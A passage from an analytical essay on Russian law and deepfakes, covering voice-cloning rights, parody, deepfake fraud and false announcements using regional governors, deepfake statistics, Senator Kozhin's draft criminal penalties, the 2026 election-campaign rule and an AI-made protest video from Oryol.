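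A 2024 dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI illustrates the problem of a stranger who sounds like a famous person. Johansson had refused to voice ChatGPT, then heard it use a voice she thought sounded very like her own. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress, whom it would not name. The resemblance alone cannot establish whether that actress was speaking naturally or OpenAI had chosen her to pass for Johansson. If OpenAI had, the case would have been closer to Midler's. If the actress was speaking naturally, giving Johansson control over the voice would have restricted someone else's use of her own voice.

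### Proof, parody and anonymous makers

A common objection to a voice right is that it is hard to prove whose voice a recording contains. Budnik and Evpak reply that pitch, timbre and strength are measurable. Experts could compare spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a recording change over time, and a neural network trained on samples of an artist's voice could estimate how closely the disputed recording matches. They admit that describing every kind of singing voice in numbers would be difficult, and that capturing a rapper's delivery would be even harder.

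Even a very close voice match would not distinguish a clone from a natural soundalike. A claimant would also need evidence of how the defendant made the recording, such as the audio files used to train the model or a message asking for a particular actor's voice. The defendant usually has this evidence, but a Russian civil court can rely on the claimant's account if the defendant withholds evidence it has a duty to produce. A company that claims to have hired someone else could reasonably be expected to show the contract, in a closed hearing if necessary.

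Parody is a more difficult problem. The Civil Code allows parodies of copyrighted works, but not of a person's image or voice. In 2020 Jay-Z's agency, Roc Nation, demanded the removal of deepfake clips in which the rapper appeared to perform a Billy Joel song and Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Under the Russian bill, the maker of such clips would have to rely on the public interest exception. This exception would probably protect satire about a politician during a public debate, but it is less certain to protect a clip of a rapper reciting Shakespeare, especially if the maker earned money from it. The sponsors could add an exception for parodies that listeners would not mistake for the real person. This would not affect Andronova's claim, because the clone of her voice was not a parody.

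A right is also of limited use against someone the victim cannot find. The victim can instead demand that the website remove the recording, since the website is easier to identify than the uploader. That works for an advertisement on a large Russian platform, but it is slow if copies keep appearing on foreign sites. Compensation is no quicker, and Khokhlova notes that moral harm is difficult to prove once a recording has spread across the internet and that courts have no clear criteria for setting the amount.

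Some deputies have proposed labelling AI-made material. According to the law firm KKMP, Bill No. 1069302-8, from November 2025, would require labels on synthetic video, and its companion, No. 1069331-8, would introduce administrative penalties for omitting them. Labels could help people who cannot recognise a fake, but these bills apparently do not cover sound on its own, so a cloned voice in a podcast would not need one. Labels would also not help an actor who is losing work to an openly synthetic copy of herself. Digital watermarks could be more useful for finding the source. Yuri Markin (2026), a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, explains in *Технологические возможности маркировки контента* that they can identify a file's owner and trace how copies spread. However, someone who makes a clone on his own computer can choose software that adds no watermark.

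## Deepfakes of officials

Officials are easy to imitate because they publish so much video of themselves. Anastasia Osipova of the security company Positive Technologies said in Izvestia's *Поймали в нейросети* (2026) that popular voice-cloning apps need only 3 to 30 seconds of speech, and that the recording's clarity matters more than its length. She said even a poor fake used to require powerful hardware and programming skills, but free tools can now make one in minutes.

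Nemkin does not appear to have commented on any particular deepfake of an official, and his closest remarks are more general. On 24 July 2026 he told RT that fraudsters most often pose as representatives of organisations that people traditionally trust or fear. In another RT article, on 1 December, he listed signs of "slopaganda", low-quality propaganda made with neural networks. That article calls him a Duma deputy and first deputy chairman of the Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence, so he evidently returned to parliament after the September election.

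### Fraud in a governor's name

In July 2026 criminals emailed residents of Sverdlovsk Region, in the Urals, inviting them to a "personal reception" with the governor, Denis Pasler, by video conference. A deepfake of Pasler appeared on the call, and the criminals frightened the victims with talk of official inspections and asked for their personal data, according to Vesti's *Жителей Свердловской области начали обманывать с помощью дипфейка губернатора* (2026). The scheme fits Nemkin's remark, since it used both trust in the governor and fear of the state.

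The regional government exposed the scheme without having to analyse the video. It said that Pasler does not hold online receptions and answers questions only on regional television and official social media accounts. This kind of check works however good the fake is, but only if people know the rule before they get the invitation.

Collecting personal data is not yet fraud, though the criminals could use it later to get into a bank account or make another call more convincing. Even if the 2024 deepfake crime bill became law, prosecutors would have to prove what the criminals intended to do with the data.

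### False public announcements

Other fakes contain no request for money or data that the maker could steal. On 27 July 2026 a video of Alexander Brechalov, the head of the Udmurt Republic, reached local social media groups through their inboxes for suggested posts. In it he seemed to say that Ukraine had attacked an oil depot and that residents urgently needed to stock up on petrol. Real drone attacks on the region made this plausible, and panic buying could have caused a shortage even if the depot was undamaged. Vesti's *В соцсетях появился дипфейк с главой Удмуртии* (2026) blames "fraudsters", although the video does not seem to have been an attempt to get money.

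Udmurtia's regional control centre traced the fake to a genuine video Brechalov had posted three days earlier, in which he gave instructions to municipal heads. The makers had replaced his speech, voice, facial expressions and gestures. Similar fakes had already imitated the heads of the Omsk, Sverdlovsk and Astrakhan regions and Krasnodar Krai.

More fakes appeared in the autumn. In September a fake video showed Ilya Seredyuk, the governor of Kemerovo Region, announcing a sharp rise in the price of basic foods because of an increase in value-added tax. His government's press service said the video was fake and there was no food shortage. In another fake, Vasily Anokhin, the governor of Smolensk Region, appeared to urge foreign airlines flying through Russian airspace to "take care of their crews". Anokhin denied it on his channel in the messaging app Max, Izvestia reported.

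Udmurtia's response is the most convincing of these because anyone can compare the fake with the original. When an official only denies a recording, people have to take the official's word for it, and an official might also deny a genuine recording because it is embarrassing. Such false denials become more believable as deepfakes become more common.

### The number of deepfakes in Russia

Dmitry Markov, the head of the technology company VisionLabs, told Izvestia that the number of unique deepfakes in Russia had reached about 900 for the year by September 2026, up from 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025. The newspaper calls this a 10.7-fold rise in two and a half years. "Unique" appears to mean that each fake counts once, however often people reuse it. Markov said that reuse leads to tens of thousands of attacks a year. The figures cover more than officials. Celebrities and business leaders are also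 traditional targets, and ordinary people are increasingly among the victims.

Izvestia does not explain how the count was made, but its totals for 2024 and 2025 are identical to those of Dialog Regions, a state-backed non-profit that looks for false information online, so the figures probably have the same origin. In a 2026 presentation, Dialog Regions says it automatically monitors 81,000 media outlets and 2.4 billion social media accounts. Its Zefir system transcribes recordings, searches for duplicates and original sources, and runs five models that detect deepfakes and one that detects generated voices. Such a count depends on what the system can recognise, so better detection could explain some of the increase.

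The growth was also uneven. Dialog Regions found 68 deepfakes in the first quarter of 2025 and 288 in the last. In August 2026 it said that the number of deepfakes made to spread disinformation in the first half of the year was 26% higher than in all of 2025, according to the regional news site ДВ-РОСС. If it used the same method, that would be about 790, leaving only about 110 for July and August. Either the increase slowed sharply or the two 2026 figures measure slightly different things.

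Monitoring public posts will also miss most private calls. Sberbank, which sees fraud from the victims' side, reports a much faster rise. Its deputy chairman, Stanislav Kuznetsov, said the number of deepfakes had grown 26-fold since the start of 2025, according to Ведомости's *Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года* (2026). In September he gave the same 26-fold figure for cases of deepfake fraud and put the losses in 2026 at more than 2 billion rubles, Regions.ru reported. VisionLabs sells face-recognition and biometric products, as its product director Tatyana Deshkina (2026) explains in *Практический опыт VisionLabs в области выявления дипфейков*, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

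None of these sources gives a national total for deepfakes of officials. In Amur Region, in the Far East, Dialog Regions found five deepfakes in the first half of 2026, four of which showed the governor, Vasily Orlov. Five cases are too few to say much about the country, but they suggest that a governor can be the main target in a region with few other famous people.

### Kozhin's draft

Senator Vladimir Kozhin's March 2026 draft law would punish deepfakes of officials more severely than most others. It would ban creating, storing, distributing or providing access to a deepfake without the consent of the person shown. If the maker could not prove consent, the law would treat the deepfake as illegal. The table gives the main criminal penalties that www1.ru lists.

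| Type of deepfake | Reported penalty |
|---|---|
| Causes serious harm, for example to reputation or privacy | Fine of up to 500,000 rubles, or up to two years' restriction of freedom |
| Made for gain, by a group, or with the use of the internet or media | Fine of up to 1 million rubles, or up to three years' imprisonment |
| Involves minors, pornography, hatred or serious consequences | Up to five years' imprisonment |
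| Concerns representatives of the authorities, or is used to provoke serious crimes | Three to seven years' imprisonment |

The minimum sentence for a deepfake of an official would equal the maximum for a harmful deepfake of a private citizen posted online. It is unclear whether prosecutors would have to show that the deepfake of an official caused harm, or who would count as "representatives of the authorities". In the Criminal Code the term covers police officers as well as governors, so a similar definition here would protect a very large number of people.

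Supporters of stronger protection can argue that deepfakes of officials also harm the state and the public. Adam Dolgiev, a mediator and member of the Association of Lawyers of Russia, says deepfakes can damage the state's reputation and public trust in its institutions. *Существующие правовые инструменты для защиты контента и бренда СМИ* (2025), a set of conference theses published by the Higher School of Economics, makes a similar point about fake accounts impersonating officials, which force the state to spend effort countering disinformation and incitement. People who learn to doubt every video of their governor may also ignore a real evacuation order.

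Existing law also leaves a gap. The Seredyuk deepfake was probably not slander, because announcing a price rise does not disgrace a governor. Using a police uniform to commit a crime already counts against an offender at sentencing, and a copy of a governor's face can serve the same purpose. That is a good reason to punish a fraudster who borrows the state's authority, as in the Pasler case, but it does not justify a special penalty for every deepfake of an official.

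The danger of a false announcement depends mainly on what it tells people to do. A fake of a hospital's chief doctor telling patients to stop taking a medicine could do more harm than a fake of a governor singing. Article 207.1 of the Code already punishes knowingly false public information about emergencies that threaten people's lives and safety, regardless of who seems to be speaking. The maximum penalty is three years' restriction of freedom. The article might well cover the Brechalov video, though probably not the one about food prices. If parliament thinks the penalty is too low, it could raise it without making it depend on the official's identity.

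Kozhin's ranking of harms is hard to defend. A pornographic deepfake of a private woman would carry up to five years, while one that attributes invented statements to a mayor could carry seven. The draft also reverses the approach of civil law, which protects a politician's image less than a private citizen's when its use serves public debate.

Satire would be at risk despite an exception for parody and caricature, because the maker would have to state the work's purpose, author and date. Requiring the author's name would end anonymous satire, and someone who mocks a powerful official may have good reason to stay anonymous. Having to explain a joke's purpose also usually weakens it. Svetlana Shomova (2025), a political scientist at the Higher School of Economics, writes in *Ah, It's So Easy to Deceive Me* that political deepfakes offer significant opportunities as well as serious risks, which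 is a reason not to treat them all as attacks. The draft would also allow deepfakes to be used without consent for defence, security and law enforcement.

The heaviest penalties would probably also fall on the wrong people, because satirists and opposition politicians who post under their own names are much easier to find than criminals. Izvestia's experts say the criminals behind deepfakes are extremely difficult to identify.

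The draft's duties for platforms look more useful against people who make deepfakes anonymously. Social networks, messengers, search engines and hosting companies would have to accept complaints about deepfakes and deal with them promptly. Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, would set the procedure for removing and blocking deepfakes. This could slow the spread of a false call to buy petrol while people might still act on it, but officials could use the same procedure to remove criticism.

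Kozhin sent the draft to the government's staff in mid-March 2026. By the end of the month the Digital Development Ministry had received it and was discussing it with businesses and other departments. It is unclear whether he has since introduced it in the Duma. If he introduces it, the part that amends the law on information would probably go to the committee where Nemkin is now first deputy chairman.

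### The election campaigning law

Parliament has already adopted a narrower rule for elections. According to www1.ru, on 2 May 2026 the president signed a law that bans AI-generated images and voices of real, fictional and dead people from campaign material without their written consent. The only exception is that candidates may use digital images of themselves.

The rule requires a rival's consent for any AI-generated depiction of them, whether or not it deceives anyone, so a clearly labelled cartoon needs consent just as a realistic fake does. This spares election commissions from having to decide what voters might believe, but it also rules out a good deal of ordinary political mockery, because few candidates would agree to let their opponents ridicule them.

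The reference to fictional people is odder, because someone who does not exist cannot consent. Read literally, the law bans AI-generated fictional people from all campaign material, even a family in the background of a poster. Parliament may have wanted to stop parties from inventing supporters, but a ban on presenting fictional people as real voters would have done that without affecting such posters.

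During voting in the September 2026 Duma election, Ella Pamfilova, the head of the Central Election Commission, said that deepfakes had already appeared and that she expected more in future. Vesti's *Памфилова рассказала о шуточном дипфейке с главой избиркома Петербурга* (2026) reports that she also described a joke deepfake that the St Petersburg election commission had made of its own chair to demonstrate how manipulation could work. This example shows that a realistic copy of an official is not harmful in itself.

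Shortly before the vote, Pamfilova warned that deepfakes could replace real events in live broadcasts, Ведомости reported. A fake broadcast of someone stuffing a ballot box is not necessarily campaign material, so the May law might not apply to it. An election official could also use the warning to dismiss a genuine recording of fraud.

### The Oryol protest video

A video from Oryol shows how hard it is to separate deception from political expression. On 5 November 2025 Ruslan Perelygin, a regional lawmaker who heads the local branch of the party A Just Russia, posted an AI-made clip on Telegram. It showed hundreds of people holding signs and chanting for Mayor Yuri Parakhin of United Russia to resign. Local deputies had reappointed Parakhin five days earlier. Perelygin accused him of ruining public transport, destroying greenery and adding more than a billion rubles to the city's debt,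 according to Meduza's *Russian lawmaker uses AI to create a fake protest* (2025).

Perelygin wrote that people were banned from protesting in the real Oryol and had come out in the digital one instead. He called the video a "creative project" and said he would stop making such videos if the law explicitly prohibited them. City officials compared the post to "provocations" by Ukrainian intelligence services, but neither the mayor's office nor the local branch of United Russia had filed a complaint by the time of the report. The lawyer Oleg Zakharov told the newspaper Kommersant that no administrative rule on public events covered a rally that existed only as a video.

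The clip is not a deepfake in the usual sense if the crowd consists of invented people, because no real person seems to say or do anything. For the same reason, Kozhin's consent rule would probably not apply. But if the final text covered any deepfake that "concerns" an official, a prosecutor might argue that a video demanding a mayor's resignation qualified. The parody exception would be an uncertain defence, since Perelygin was making a demand rather than imitating anyone.

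Even if the May 2026 law had been in force, it would not have applied either, because Perelygin was not campaigning in an election. If his party used the same clip in a Duma campaign, the invented protesters would probably make it illegal, though the risk of deceiving viewers would be the same.

Anyone who read Perelygin's caption knew that the protest had not happened. Someone who saw the clip without it might have believed that hundreds of people had defied the ban, and so been misled about public opinion, though not about the mayor. A visible label inside the video would largely solve that problem and leave the criticism intact. If Perelygin had instead posted a realistic, unlabelled fake of Parakhin announcing his resignation, residents might have believed that they no longer had a mayor. With a clear label, that video would be satire, but under Kozhin's draft Perelygin could still face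 at least three years in prison if a court decided that he had not met the conditions for parody.
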